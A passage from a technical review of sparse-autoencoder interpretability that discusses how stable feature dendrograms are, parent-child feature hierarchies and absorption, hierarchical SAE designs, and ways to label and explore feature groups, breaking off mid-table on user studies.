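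In one of their artificial datasets, with 200 inputs, a group of 60 items forms at 0.95 and joins the rest at 0.96. These two joins swap order or tie in a third of the resamples, so the data don't support treating the 60 as a separate group. In a second dataset, the group forms at 0.88 and joins the rest at 0.96, with a p-value of 0.003. Many upper joins in a tree of features could be as close together as those in the first dataset, though a sample of thousands of documents would resolve smaller gaps. For language, resampling should again be by document.

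An older program, pvclust, rebuilds the tree for every resample and checks which of the original groups reappear. This tests more of the procedure but takes far longer. Requiring exactly the same members is also too strict for large groups. A better measure is each group's overlap with the most similar group in the new tree. If 36 of a group's 40 features return along with four new ones, the Jaccard similarity is 36/44, or 0.82.

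The researcher can use the same score after changing the linkage, the firing threshold or the rank of the NMF. These are the main settings to vary for a tree of decoder vectors, because the vectors don't depend on a sample of inputs after training.

### Retraining the SAE

The hardest stability test is to retrain the SAE with a different seed, meaning different random starting weights, and build a second tree. A group can reappear with the same members only if those features reappear, and many don't. Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of features reappeared for Llama 3 8B and 42% for Pythia-160M, which are among the lowest figures. They also found that agreement between seeds falls with larger dictionaries and with more features active at once, and rises with longer training.

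Gerasimov and colleagues measured this feature by feature. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on the same GPT-2 activations, and counted a feature as matched in another SAE if the decoder cosine was at least 0.7. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and 10% in at most 5%. The unstable features fired less often, and removing them damaged the reconstruction less. Explanations of unstable features mentioned word fragments much more often than those of stable features (38.9% against 11.3%).

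The gap between 30% and 75% does not mean that the studies conflict. Gerasimov and colleagues matched features by decoder vectors alone, which is a looser rule than Paulo and Belrose's. The models and the sites within them differ as well. The type of SAE also matters:

| SAE type (GPT-2, layer 7) | Features active at once | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
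| TopK (keeps the k strongest) | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The SAEs with the penalty are the most stable but reconstruct the activations worst. More training reduced the unstable share of the TopK dictionary until it levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on different amounts of data. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens had a strict match in an SAE trained on 500 million tokens, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to its final quality with the smaller amounts of data, so good reconstruction does not imply that the features, or a tree built from them, would reappear with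 more data.

The most encouraging result for a taxonomy is that features close to others tend to be more stable across training seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with three seeds on Pythia-70M and computed each feature's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. Given one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the closer neighbours about 82% of the time. The corresponding figure for firing rate was 61%. Lim and colleagues had expected instead that isolated directions would be the ones every SAE has to find.

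They also ruled out the possibility that features in crowded regions match better simply because they have more candidates. When they rotated the second dictionary at random, which keeps its crowded regions but moves them elsewhere, crowding no longer predicted the best matches. Matched features also fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. So features in tight decoder groups are the most likely to reappear in another dictionary, and outliers are the least likely. This depends on a reasonable SAE. The stable share was 64% with 64 features active at once and 56% with 128, but only 3% with 256, where most features hardly ever fired.

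These figures may be optimistic, because the SAEs in a comparison are usually trained on the same data in the same order. A similar direction also doesn't guarantee a similar effect. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed features from two image models, then separately removed each feature's match from an SAE trained with another seed. The two removals had nearly the same effect on the output for 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. The share was zero when the matches were shuffled.

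None of these studies builds a tree from each seed to see which groups return. Gerasimov and colleagues did find, however, that unstable features lie mostly in a lower-dimensional subspace that is nearly the same in every SAE. In an artificial dataset, they placed 20 true features in a plane. SAEs with different seeds divided the plane differently, so a learned feature there reappeared only about 25% of the time, but the plane remained recognisable. A group of features could likewise be real even if no member survives retraining.

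Scoring groups by exact membership would miss such a family. It would also often reject ordinary groups. If ten features each had an independent 75% chance of reappearing, all ten would reappear only about 6% of the time. An alternative is to put the features from both seeds into a single tree, which is possible because both SAEs describe the same activations. A group that both runs found should contain features from each. If features were grouped at random, a group of ten would come entirely from one seed only about 0.2% of the time, so such a group is probably specific to one training run.

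### Evidence from outside the tree

A group can pass every test so far and still mean nothing to a person. The remaining checks compare the groups with information that was not used in the clustering.

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose 1,000 classes belong to a tree of categories called WordNet. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on each of the 40 layers of DINOv2, an image model that had learned without labels. For each feature, they listed the classes that activated it and found the smallest WordNet category containing all of them. The feature's coverage is

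number of classes that activate it / number of classes in that category

One feature in layer 24 responded to seven of ImageNet's roughly 59 bird classes, giving it a coverage of 0.119. Most other features in that layer responded to one class or to many unrelated ones. Layer 36 had 90 features that responded to more than one class and had a coverage of exactly 1. Their categories included whales, warships, woodwind instruments, and sharks and rays.

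This is good evidence that some single features match human categories, but those 90 features are less than 1% of the dictionary, and full coverage is easier to reach for a small category. Olson and colleagues report no baseline with shuffled class labels. They also write in their discussion that the early layers match more strongly, which contradicts their results. They didn't cluster the features, so the study provides no direct evidence about dendrograms. The same measure could easily be applied to a dendrogram by listing the classes that activate the features in a branch, computing the branch's coverage, and repeating the calculation with the features shuffled between branches.

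A poor match with human categories is harder to interpret. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) grouped words such as "hawk" and "penguin" by how many active SAE features they share. These groups matched human categories no better than groups based on the cosine between the model's ordinary activations, and their best adjusted mutual information score was usually lower. The overlaps followed the model's own similarities more closely than they followed human judgements. These are clusters of words, but a tree of features could also be faithful to the model and look strange to a person.

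A language model can also judge whether a group makes sense. One informal forum post describes a test of this on clusters of activations from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In each of 500 trials, the judge received 20 text snippets from one cluster and 20 decoys, each from a different cluster, and had to pick the set that came from a single cluster. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with about 79% when the sets came from individual SAE features and 50% for random guessing.

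The test grouped activations, so it does not show that clusters of features are coherent. The comparison with SAE features is also unfair, as the post acknowledges. The top 20 snippets for each of the broadest clusters came from about 161,000 candidates and were extremely typical, while an SAE feature's top 20 came from about 39 and included many weak examples. Accuracy was already close to its maximum with only 64 clusters and hardly improved with 2,048, so the test could not help decide where to cut a dendrogram.

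A version for feature trees could show the judge several features from one group and draw the decoys from neighbouring branches. Decoys drawn from the whole dictionary can be too easy to spot, such as a computer code feature among cookery features. If the judge can't tell one branch from its sibling, the cut between them is probably too fine to be useful. Running the same test on groups from a randomly initialised model would show how much of the score could come from repeated words alone.

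## Whether a dendrogram shows general and specific concepts

In an ordinary taxonomy, "bird" is a category that contains "rooster". A feature dictionary may have a feature for each, but a dendrogram puts every feature at a tip of the tree, so neither contains the other. The joins above them each have a height and a list of members. Unlike a feature, a join has no direction in activation space and no activation strength on an input, and its members need not share a concept that a person could name.

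Joins are also symmetric, so if bird and rooster merge at 0.4, the tree shows that they are close but not which is more general. And each feature has only one place in the tree, although a rooster is both a kind of bird and a common sight on farms.

### A parent-child graph of four features

Suppose we run an SAE on 10,000 photographs. A bird feature fires on 400 of them, a farm feature on 200, a chicken feature on 50 and a rooster feature on 20. The last two columns of the table give conditional probabilities, such as the share of photographs where the rooster feature fires on which the chicken feature also fires.

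| Rarer feature (R) | Commoner feature (C) | Shared photographs | Jaccard distance | P(C fires, given R) | P(R fires, given C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooster | Chicken | 19 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Rooster | Farm | 19 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Rooster | Bird | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Chicken | Farm | 30 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Chicken | Bird | 49 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| Farm | Bird | 40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

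With average linkage on the Jaccard distances, rooster and chicken merge at 0.63, farm joins them at 0.88, and bird joins last at 0.92. The tree therefore puts roosters closer to farms than to birds. The bird feature fires on so many photographs that most of them contain no chicken, which makes its distance from the rooster and chicken features large. Correlation has the same problem, since two features with such different firing rates can't have a correlation above 0.22.

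A parent-child graph uses the conditional probabilities instead. It draws a link from a general feature p to a specific feature c if

P(p fires | c fires) = (inputs on which both fire) / (inputs on which c fires)

is above some threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, the example has links from chicken, farm and bird to rooster, and from bird to chicken. The link from bird to rooster is redundant, because a path already runs from bird through chicken to rooster. Removing such shortcuts, a step called transitive reduction, leaves bird above chicken, chicken above rooster, and farm as a second parent of rooster.

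This graph shows that birds are the broader category, which the dendrogram didn't. But it shows the link between roosters and farms in the same way, although a rooster is not a kind of farm. A high conditional probability shows only that one feature nearly always accompanies another.

An early method of this type appeared in 2024 in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, which studied SAEs for abstracts of astronomy and computer science papers. The method divides the number of abstracts on which two features both fire by the number on which one of them fires, and discards values below 0.1. From the remaining links it builds a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through the strongest links that form no loops. It points each link from the more common feature to the rarer one, and calls a starting feature and everything below it a "feature family". It then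 removes the parents and repeats the process, for three rounds in total, so families can overlap.

With a symmetric similarity, the links of a maximum spanning tree are the joins that single linkage would make. The method is therefore close to a single-linkage dendrogram with arrows whose directions depend only on how often features fire. If two features for related topics often fire together, the more common topic becomes the parent even if it is no more general.

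The typical family had five to seven features. In the smallest astronomy dictionary, children fired with their parent about 11 times as often as with one another, as we would expect if the children were separate subtopics. The ratio was only 1.2 in the largest computer science dictionary, so parents there hardly differed from their children. Between 23% and 41% of the features belonged to a family with a reliable description.

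### How absorption hides a parent

Absorption occurs when a general feature fires weakly or not at all on inputs where a more specific feature represents the general concept instead. For example, a feature for female names might fire on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because the dictionary has a separate feature for "Lily".

The sparsity penalty favors this, just as it favors merging two features that always fire together into one. Suppose the network represents birds by a direction b and roosters by a perpendicular direction r, both of length 1, so a photograph of a rooster has the activation b + r. A rooster feature with the decoder vector (b + r)/√2 can reconstruct that activation by itself. The bird feature can then stop firing on roosters while still firing on every other bird.

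In the example, suppose absorption stops the bird feature from firing on 16 of the 19 rooster photographs, all of which also activate the chicken feature. The probability that bird fires given rooster drops from 0.95 to 0.15. Given chicken, it drops from 0.98 to 0.66, because roosters make up a large part of the chicken photographs. Both probabilities are now below the 0.9 threshold, so the graph loses its links from bird to rooster and chicken. The rooster feature keeps chicken and farm as parents, but the graph no longer shows that chickens are birds.

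Absorption also distorts distances based on activation. If it is complete, the bird and rooster features never fire together, so their Jaccard distance is 1, the same as for bird and tax law. But the cosine between their decoder vectors rises from 0, between b and r, to 0.71, between b and (b + r)/√2. In this simplified case, a decoder tree shows the relationship only because absorption has damaged the general feature.

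### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Grandien and colleagues tested how well SAE features form hierarchies in image models. They began with seven requirements, each with a measure that needs no human labels:

| Requirement | What it asks | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A person can understand each feature | How similar the images that activate it are |
| Hierarchical abstractness | Children are more specific than parents | Share of links where the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
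| Sibling similarity | Children of one parent are related | Cosine between averages of the children's top 20 images |
| Activation implication | The parent fires whenever the child does | Share of the child's firings that include the parent |
| Activation dominance | The parent is usually at least as strong as the child | Share of their joint firings where this holds |
| Frequent refinement | An active parent usually has an active child | Share of the parent's firings that include a child |
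| Conditional correlation | Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation of the parent's strength with its strongest child's, when any child fires |

A dendrogram can't meet the second requirement or any of the last four, because none of its features is a parent of another. Only the first and third requirements apply, the first to single features and the third to the members of a group.

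In ImageNet's human-made category tree, the abstractness measure correctly rated the child as more specific than its parent in 94% of the links. However, the measure treats a feature as general if its images are unlike one another, which is also true of a feature with no clear meaning.

Grandien and colleagues trained six types of SAE, most with 6,144 features and all with about 64 active at once, on three image encoders. CLIP learned from images and text together, DINOv2 learned from images alone, and Gemma-4 E2B is a language model that accepts images. One SAE type, H-SAE, comes with its own hierarchy. For the other five, the team linked two features as parent and child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. They ignored features that fired on fewer than 20 of 500,000 images and removed tiny families. They also removed any parent whose children made up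 5% or more of the dictionary, because a feature that fires on nearly every image would otherwise become the parent of nearly every other feature.

The table shows the graphs for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

| SAE type | What is distinctive about it | Features in the graph | At the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the 64 strongest features | 2,120 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | Must also reconstruct with only its first 96 features, its first 288, and so on | 1,012 | 2 |
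| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | Must reconstruct with its 64 strongest features, its 128 strongest, and so on | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| EWG-SAE | Penalises separate groups of features by different amounts | 974 | 3 |
| Matching pursuit | Picks features one at a time | 0 | 0 |
| H-SAE | Gives each of 361 general features its own 16 specific ones | 6,137 | 0 |

Most of these hierarchies have about two levels, with a general feature and a set of narrower ones below it. Even in a plain TopK SAE, child features were more specific than their parents and related to one another, though the SAE's graph left out almost two-thirds of the dictionary.

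Only the nested-sparsity Matryoshka SAE had a substantial third level. One of its families goes from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs, with angels also placed under birds. Another puts swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", presumably because CLIP learned from text in which they share a word. Some of the lower levels may consist of near-duplicates, since about 1,700 of this SAE's features had a sibling with a Jaccard similarity above 0.5, mostly at those levels. Specificity also rose clearly from the first level to the second, but hardly at all below that.

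The matching-pursuit SAE produced no graph because its similar features rarely fire together. Grandien and colleagues built one with a different similarity measure, but the child was more specific than its parent in only 3% of the links.

Absorption was a problem for every type, including in a "soft" form where both features fire but a strongly active child can weaken its parent's activation. In the last example, suppose the rooster feature's decoder vector contains 0.3 of the bird direction, and reconstructing a photograph takes 1 unit of that direction in total. The bird feature then has to supply 0.7 when rooster fires at strength 1, but only 0.1 when rooster fires at strength 3, so the photograph with the clearest rooster has the weakest bird activation.

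The correlation between parent and child features was positive on average in every SAE, but each SAE had many families in which it was negative. A dendrogram built from activation strengths would place these parents and children too far apart, but one built only from whether each feature fires would avoid this problem, since both features still fire.

The 90% rule admits only children that nearly always fire with their parents, so these graphs exclude the worst cases of absorption. Using a different threshold or similarity measure changed the size of the graphs but not the main differences between SAE types. The results were broadly similar across the three encoders, which suggests that the way SAEs are trained causes most of the problems.

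### Why coverage is not enough

A conditional probability near 1 means that the parent's activations cover the child's. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from GPT-2 Small in which complete coverage links unrelated features. One feature fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today", "morning" and weekday names. By coverage, its children include a feature for Monday, as well as an unrelated one for "Republican" and "Democrat". The time feature fires on those political words, but only weakly.

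Another feature has no apparent meaning and fires on 20% of tokens. Its decoder vector is close to the direction in which the model's activations vary most. Many specific features fire only when it does, so coverage would make it their parent.

Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear classifier to recognise the tokens on which the child fires, and take the direction that it learns, d*, as the true direction of the child's concept. The score for a parent p and a child c is

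min(d* · d_c, d* · d_p)

where d_c and d_p are their decoder vectors. The score is high only if both features add something in the direction of the child's concept. The time feature scores well as a parent of Monday and badly as a parent of the political feature.

The second condition can't replace the first. A feature for number prefixes, which fires on "Mon" and "Poly", matched the Monday direction better than the time feature did. The first condition, coverage, excludes the prefix feature because it doesn't fire everywhere the Monday feature does.

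Cao and colleagues also measured the cosine between parent and child decoder vectors. Among pairs with complete coverage, its absolute value averaged only 0.06 in an ordinary TopK SAE and 0.04 in their own design, compared with the roughly 0.03 expected for random directions in GPT-2 Small. Some of these pairs are presumably false, but a parent and child without absorption seem to be almost perpendicular. A decoder tree would then join them near the top, and an activation tree often does the same because their firing rates differ so much.

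Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, report the most extreme result about coverage. They trained SAEs on Pythia-160M at seven points in the model's training and identified a "scaffold" of 51 features that persisted through most of it. They linked a broad feature to a narrower one when the broad feature fired in most of the places the narrow one did. Of the 916 links in the hierarchy below the scaffold, they classed 99.6% as predictive rather than taxonomic, meaning the broad feature helps predict where the narrow one fires but is not a more general version of it. Of the links outside the scaffold, they classed 95.2% as predictive.

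The percentage depends on a narrow definition. A link counted as taxonomic only if the two features shared at least half of their eight strongest tokens. A bird feature might respond most to "bird" and "birds", and a rooster feature to "rooster" and "cockerel". The two features would share no top tokens, so the link would count as predictive even though a rooster is a bird.

The one hierarchy that Stecher and colleagues trace in detail supports their conclusion better than the percentage does. Its top feature is for words that open a sentence, such as "However" and "If". The features below it include ones for slashes, hashtags and line breaks, and only three of the broad features under it are real specialisations. Evidently, one feature often fires within another's range even when the two have little to do with each other.

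### Hierarchies learned in training

Another approach is to train the SAE so that its features form a hierarchy. Matryoshka SAEs do this indirectly by nesting their dictionaries. If the bird feature is among the first 96 features and the rooster feature comes later, the bird feature still has to fire on a photograph of a rooster, because the first 96 must reconstruct the photograph by themselves. This reduces absorption but does not record which features are children of which, so someone still has to build the graph afterwards.

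H-SAE, which Muchane and colleagues proposed in 2025, fixes the links between general and specific features in advance. Its top layer selects 32 general features for an input, and each selected feature can activate one of the 16 specific features assigned to it. When Grandien and colleagues tested H-SAE on images, the general and specific features fired consistently with each other, but their meanings matched poorly. One general feature responded to kitchens and living rooms, while the specific features below it had no clear connection to either. These tests covered only image encoders, so H-SAE may do better on text.

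The similarly named HSAE, from Luo and colleagues (2026), trains several SAEs together and learns links between their features, with each child feature having a single parent. During training, it constrains the structure and deliberately perturbs the features.

Tree SAE also gives each child a single parent, and it enforces coverage with a gate:

f*_c(x) = f_c(x) if the parent is active, and 0 otherwise

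A child therefore can't fire without its parent. To encourage the second condition as well, training adds up the reconstruction errors after each of the L layers of the tree:

Σₗ ‖x − (x̂₁ + … + x̂ₗ)‖², for l from 1 to L

where x̂ₗ is the contribution of layer l. The parents have to produce a reasonable reconstruction before the children refine it. Every few thousand steps, the method moves inactive children to parents that account for a large share of the remaining error, so the tree changes as training goes on.

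In Cao and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 Small, Tree SAEs matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and had many more pairs that met both conditions. Children of the same parent fired together less than 3% of the time, so they seem to cover different cases. However, the rigid structure left Tree SAEs with more dead features than other SAEs, and some of their links still failed the second condition.

### Features with several parents

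In a single-parent tree, whether learned in training or drawn as a dendrogram, a rooster feature could have "chicken" or "farm" as its parent, but not both. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Trees Are Not Enough* that this restriction loses real structure. Their adaptive graph SAE (AG-SAE) lets each feature have no parents, one parent or several, and evaluates each possible set of parents as a whole.

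All the parents in the set P must usually be active when the child c is. They must also resemble what the child adds to the reconstruction, by the score

1 − E‖z_c d_c − Σ z_p d_p‖² / E‖z_c d_c‖²

Here z is a feature's strength, the sum runs over the parents in P, and E is the average over inputs on which the child fires. The method accepts a set of parents only if it scores better than the alternatives, including smaller sets, by a margin, and if the child still improves the reconstruction once its parents are present. The method then retrains the SAE to fit the graph, moves parent-like content from children back to their parents, and builds the graph again.

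On Gemma-2-2B, AG-SAE assigned at least one parent to 7,091 of about 30,700 active features, and 23.6% of the features with a parent had more than one. About 65% of the features had neither parents nor children.

In the main example, a feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which respond to expressions about appeals, to the words "appeal" and "appellant", and to parties in litigation. All three parents were active on 442 of the 484 tokens where the child fired, and the child fired on 442 of the 448 tokens where all three were active. It fired on at most 38% of the tokens where any given parent was active. The child corresponds closely to the overlap of its parents, which a single link between parent and child could not show. But two of the parents respond to nearly the same words, so they may be fragments of one split feature. Shen and colleagues chose this example because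 it was easy to read.

Shen and colleagues first compared the methods on artificial data with 24 known features, of which eight had no parent, eight had one and eight had two. AG-SAE recovered every feature and every set of parents. HSAE recovered 23 of the features but only two of the eight single-parent links, so a method that finds the right features may still miss how they are related.

They then sampled links from SAEs trained on Gemma and tested whether each link held up on new data, whether the child added something beyond its parents, and whether a language model judged the relationship sensible from the features' labels.

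| Method | Absorption score (lower is better) | Single-parent links judged sensible | All links passing all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SAE, graph added afterwards | 51 | 69% | 41% |
| Matryoshka SAE, graph added afterwards | 13 | 30% | 25% |
| HSAE | 10 | 57% | 51% |
| Tree SAE | 5 | 23% | 19% |
| AG-SAE | 9 | 77% | 70% |

Tree SAE has the least absorption and the worst links, which conflicts with the good results that Cao and colleagues report. The disagreement may come partly from the tests. The AG-SAE score above favours pairs whose decoder vectors overlap in direction, because it can't be greater than zero when the parent's and child's vectors are perpendicular. In Tree SAE, these vectors are nearly perpendicular. Two of the three tests also resemble the rules that AG-SAE uses to choose its links, which gives AG-SAE an advantage.

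The language model's judgements are more independent because they played no part in building the graph. On those judgements, AG-SAE's lead over a plain SAE with a graph added afterwards is much smaller, at 77% to 69% for single-parent links and 75% to 58% for links with several parents. The plain SAE also did better than every other hierarchical method on the same judgements. A researcher who already has a plain SAE may therefore not need to retrain it to find sensible links, though severe absorption will still hide many of them.

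### The case for the dendrogram

A dendrogram implies less than any of these graphs, so it requires fewer assumptions. It doesn't require a general feature to fire whenever a specific one does, which absorption often prevents, or even to be in the dictionary.

The strongest argument for a dendrogram is that it can group specific features even when the dictionary has no general feature that covers them. Feature splitting can leave a dictionary with separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation. A parent-child graph would then have no parent for them and would probably leave them isolated. A dendrogram can still put them in one branch if the distances between them are small, and a reader can name the branch. The compass features in GPT-2 Small formed a group this way, which did not require a feature for "direction".

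Dendrogram clustering also works on any trained dictionary, while H-SAE, HSAE, Tree SAE and AG-SAE require training a new SAE. The matching-pursuit SAE for CLIP gave no conditional-probability graph. Grandien and colleagues used about 65 GPU-hours to train their SAEs and 225 to score the hierarchies, whereas an ordinary computer can cluster the decoder vectors of a 6,144-feature dictionary.

However, a dendrogram saves little computation compared with a graph added afterwards. The counts used to calculate a Jaccard distance also give both conditional probabilities, so anyone who builds an activation tree from on-off records already has the data for a basic graph. Grandien and colleagues consider the firing requirements less important for exploring concepts than for steering a model, where changing a parent should have a predictable effect on its children. For exploration, a dendrogram with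 a few added links may be enough.

One way to add them is to list, next to each feature, the more common features that fire on at least 90% of its inputs. The search should cover the whole dictionary, because a parent can be in a distant branch, as bird was in the example. Dividing each conditional probability by the parent's overall firing rate helps remove features that fire on everything. For bird and rooster, the result is 0.95/0.04, or about 24, while a feature that fires on 95% of all photographs would get about 1. If an expected parent is missing from the list, comparing its decoder vector with the child's can help detect absorption. A high cosine between the two, combined with few shared firings, suggests that the child fires in place of the parent on some inputs.

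## Labelling the groups and whether they help people explore

The branches of a dendrogram still need names, because someone who opens a large tree sees perhaps a dozen names at the top and uses them to decide where to look next. If a name is wrong, they may never reach the features under it.

### Ways to name a branch

The easiest way to name a group is to reuse the explanation of the feature closest to its centre. This works well for tight groups, although the compass group in GPT-2 Small might end up labelled "west". In a broad branch, the centre may fall between several families of features, and the closest feature could come from any of them.

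Another way to label a branch is to look for inputs that activate many of its features. If 12 of a branch's 15 features fire somewhere on the same page of a cookbook, the branch is probably about cooking. It's better to rank inputs by how many features fire than by total activation, because otherwise one very active feature could determine the label. Features for Monday and Tuesday seldom fire on the same token, so a branch of weekdays needs paragraphs or whole documents as inputs.

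The inputs should also include some weaker activations, because a name based only on the strongest ones can be too narrow. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) shows a feature of a news classifier whose strongest activations are about nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones seem to be about international conflict in general.

*ConceptViz* takes keywords from the explanations of a group's members. The score of a word t in a group c is

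(uses of t in c / all words in c) × log(number of groups / number of groups that contain t)

and the five highest-scoring words become the label. The second factor favours words that few groups use, which can go wrong in large groups. At the coarsest setting, ten groups share 16,384 features, or about 1,640 each. Suppose "music" makes up 2% of the words in one group, and a single explanation in each of the other nine also mentions music. The factor is then log(10/10) = 0, so "music" can't beat any word that scores above zero. "Sonata" could become part of the label instead, even if only one member mentions it. Counting how often each group uses a word, rather than whether it appears at all, would avoid this.

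A language model can also name a group by summarising the explanations of its features. It can use a word such as "direction" that appears in none of the explanations. But it will write an equally fluent summary of 15 unrelated features, so a good-sounding name is no evidence that the group is coherent.

Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *INSIGHT*, name features without explanations. Their SAE works on a version of CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space, so they can compare a feature's decoder vector directly with the vectors of words and short phrases. For a specific feature, they first add the decoder vectors of its parents in a parent-child graph. The chosen name is the phrase v with the highest value of

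cos(b + dᵢ + Σ dₐ, T(v))

where dᵢ is the feature's decoder vector, the sum runs over its parents a, b is the SAE's constant offset and T(v) is the phrase's vector. The parents matter because this SAE is a Matryoshka type, in which specific features supply only what the general ones leave out. If a sailboat feature adds little more than the sail to a general boat feature, its own vector might be closest to "cloth". A researcher could name a branch of a dendrogram in a similar way from its members' average decoder vector, but only for a model that represents text in the same space.

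### When a name hides a mixed group

Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" family in CLIP that mixes swimming pools with billiards. The name fits every member, so a reader who sees only the name has no reason to suspect the mixture.

Broad names can hide even more variation among features. The appendix of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* lists features that its analysts categorised as "Programming, glyphs, and emojis". Some respond to keyboard shortcuts or web programming code, as the name suggests, but one responds to colour words in figure legends, and another responds to "eyes", "dry" and "nasal" as well as "yml" and "compile".

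The labelling procedure itself may have created one of the groups in the same paper. A language model, GPT5-mini, explained each feature from the 16 contexts that activated it most, in which double angle brackets marked the active token. Several of the explanations describe these brackets as part of the original text. One describes emojis, arrows or symbols placed inside them to mark categories or new items. The paper reports a subcluster of "placeholder markers" that includes the brackets. Some features in it may respond to such markers, but others may be there only because their explanations share a mistake. A language model asked to name the group by summarising the same explanations would repeat the mistake.

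Drawing features at random could help a test catch a mixed group. Suppose a branch has 20 features about cookery and 10 about laboratory procedures. The centre is probably nearer the cookery features, so the five most central features could all be about cookery, and someone who read only those would name the branch "cooking". Five features drawn at random would all be about cookery only 11% of the time.

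A researcher can set aside ten random members of the branch before anyone names it. On average, 3.3 of them will be laboratory features, and the chance of getting none is about 0.6%. A judge then looks at inputs that activate each held-out feature, without seeing its explanation, and decides whether the name fits. The judge should do the same for features from the neighbouring branch, since a vague name can fit both branches. If "cooking" fits seven of the ten held-out members and one of ten neighbours, the difference is 60 percentage points. "Procedures with several steps" might fit all ten members but also nine of the neighbours, a difference of only 10 points.

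*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* uses a similar test for single features. One language model names a feature after reading the five abstracts that activate it most and some that don't activate it. A second model is given the name and shown six other abstracts one at a time, three of which activate the feature. For each abstract, it rates its confidence that the feature is active from −1 to 1. The median correlation between these ratings and the truth was 0.85 to 0.98 for the astronomy dictionaries and 0.65 to 0.71 for the computer science ones. To test a branch, one would replace the abstracts with features from inside and outside the branch.

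Scores were higher for smaller dictionaries, probably because their features are coarser and easier to name. But within a single dictionary, Wittenmayer and colleagues found that people rated the most frequently active features as slightly less consistent and named them slightly less reliably. So it is unclear whether broad branches will be easier or harder to name than narrow ones.

People can also act as judges. *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023) studied directions that separate the different things a single neuron responds to. Participants tried to spot an intruder among images for one such direction. In other questions, they agreed with a proposed name 97% of the time, though that figure covers only four sets of images. People also tend to accept a plausible name, so a test of this kind should include some wrong ones.

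### Maps, graphs and tables

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* presents Concept Explorer, a tool that arranges the explanations of 36,864 features from the small language model SmolLM2 on a map with several levels. The tool links similar explanations and simulates random walks along the links. The explanations that the walks visit most often become landmarks, which form a smaller, coarser map. The tool repeats this process to build further levels, each with its own UMAP layout. A user can select a landmark and open the region it represents on the level below.

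A landmark, unlike a join in a dendrogram, is an actual feature with inputs that a person can read, so every region has an example. In the paper's use case, one landmark represented 20 features, and opening it separated programming tokens, placeholder markers and list separators. The map is built from explanations, not firing rates, so a concept looks "rare" on it when few other explanations are similar. A feature that fires often could also look rare if its explanation is muddled.

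Yan and colleagues argue against starting from a map of the whole dictionary, because such maps distort neighbourhoods, draw points on top of one another and include many poor features. Their SAE Semantic Explorer starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday ones in 53 categories. It retrieves features whose explanations have a text similarity above 0.5 to any concept on the list, then shows them on a UMAP map and in a ball mapper graph.

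Ball mapper picks a feature as a centre and puts every feature within a chosen radius into its "ball". It then picks another centre from the features not yet in a ball, and repeats this until every feature is in at least one. Each ball becomes a node of the graph, and a link joins any two balls that share a feature.

For example, suppose features for sugar, honey, bee and wasp lie along a line at 0, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and the radius is 0.4. If sugar is the first centre, its ball contains sugar and honey. If bee is the next centre, its ball contains honey, bee and wasp, so honey links the two balls. A dendrogram would merge honey with bee first and add sugar and wasp later, without showing that honey belongs near both ends. But the link depends on the choice of centres. If honey is the first centre, its ball contains sugar, honey and bee, and the second ball contains bee and wasp, so bee becomes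 the link.

Yan and colleagues show a ball with features for sugar, honey and bee, which they interpret as a boundary between food and animals. In another example, a search for "fox" returned features about Fox News in layer after layer, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Perhaps the features' directions also reflect the animal while their explanations mention only the broadcaster, in which case the neighbour shows something the explanations leave out. The developers chose both examples to show what the tool can do.

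For a specific question about a model's behaviour, a ranked table of features may be enough. SAEfarer, which Kerrigan and colleagues built for models that classify text, ranks each feature by the model's performance on the texts that activate it. With a news classifier, a user can ask which features appear most often in science articles that the model mistakes for business news. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking shows only a correlation, so such a feature need not cause the error. The same calculation would work for a branch, by pooling the articles that activate its features. The earlier NeuroCartography tool already used grouping for this kind of exploration, identifying clusters of image-model neurons that activate for the same concept.

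### What the user studies measured

Wittenmayer and colleagues ran the largest of the three studies considered here. They tested a dictionary of 8,192 features for small image patches, along with a parent-child graph of those features. They recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and planned for five people to answer each question.

| Task | Real items | Random items | Participants kept |
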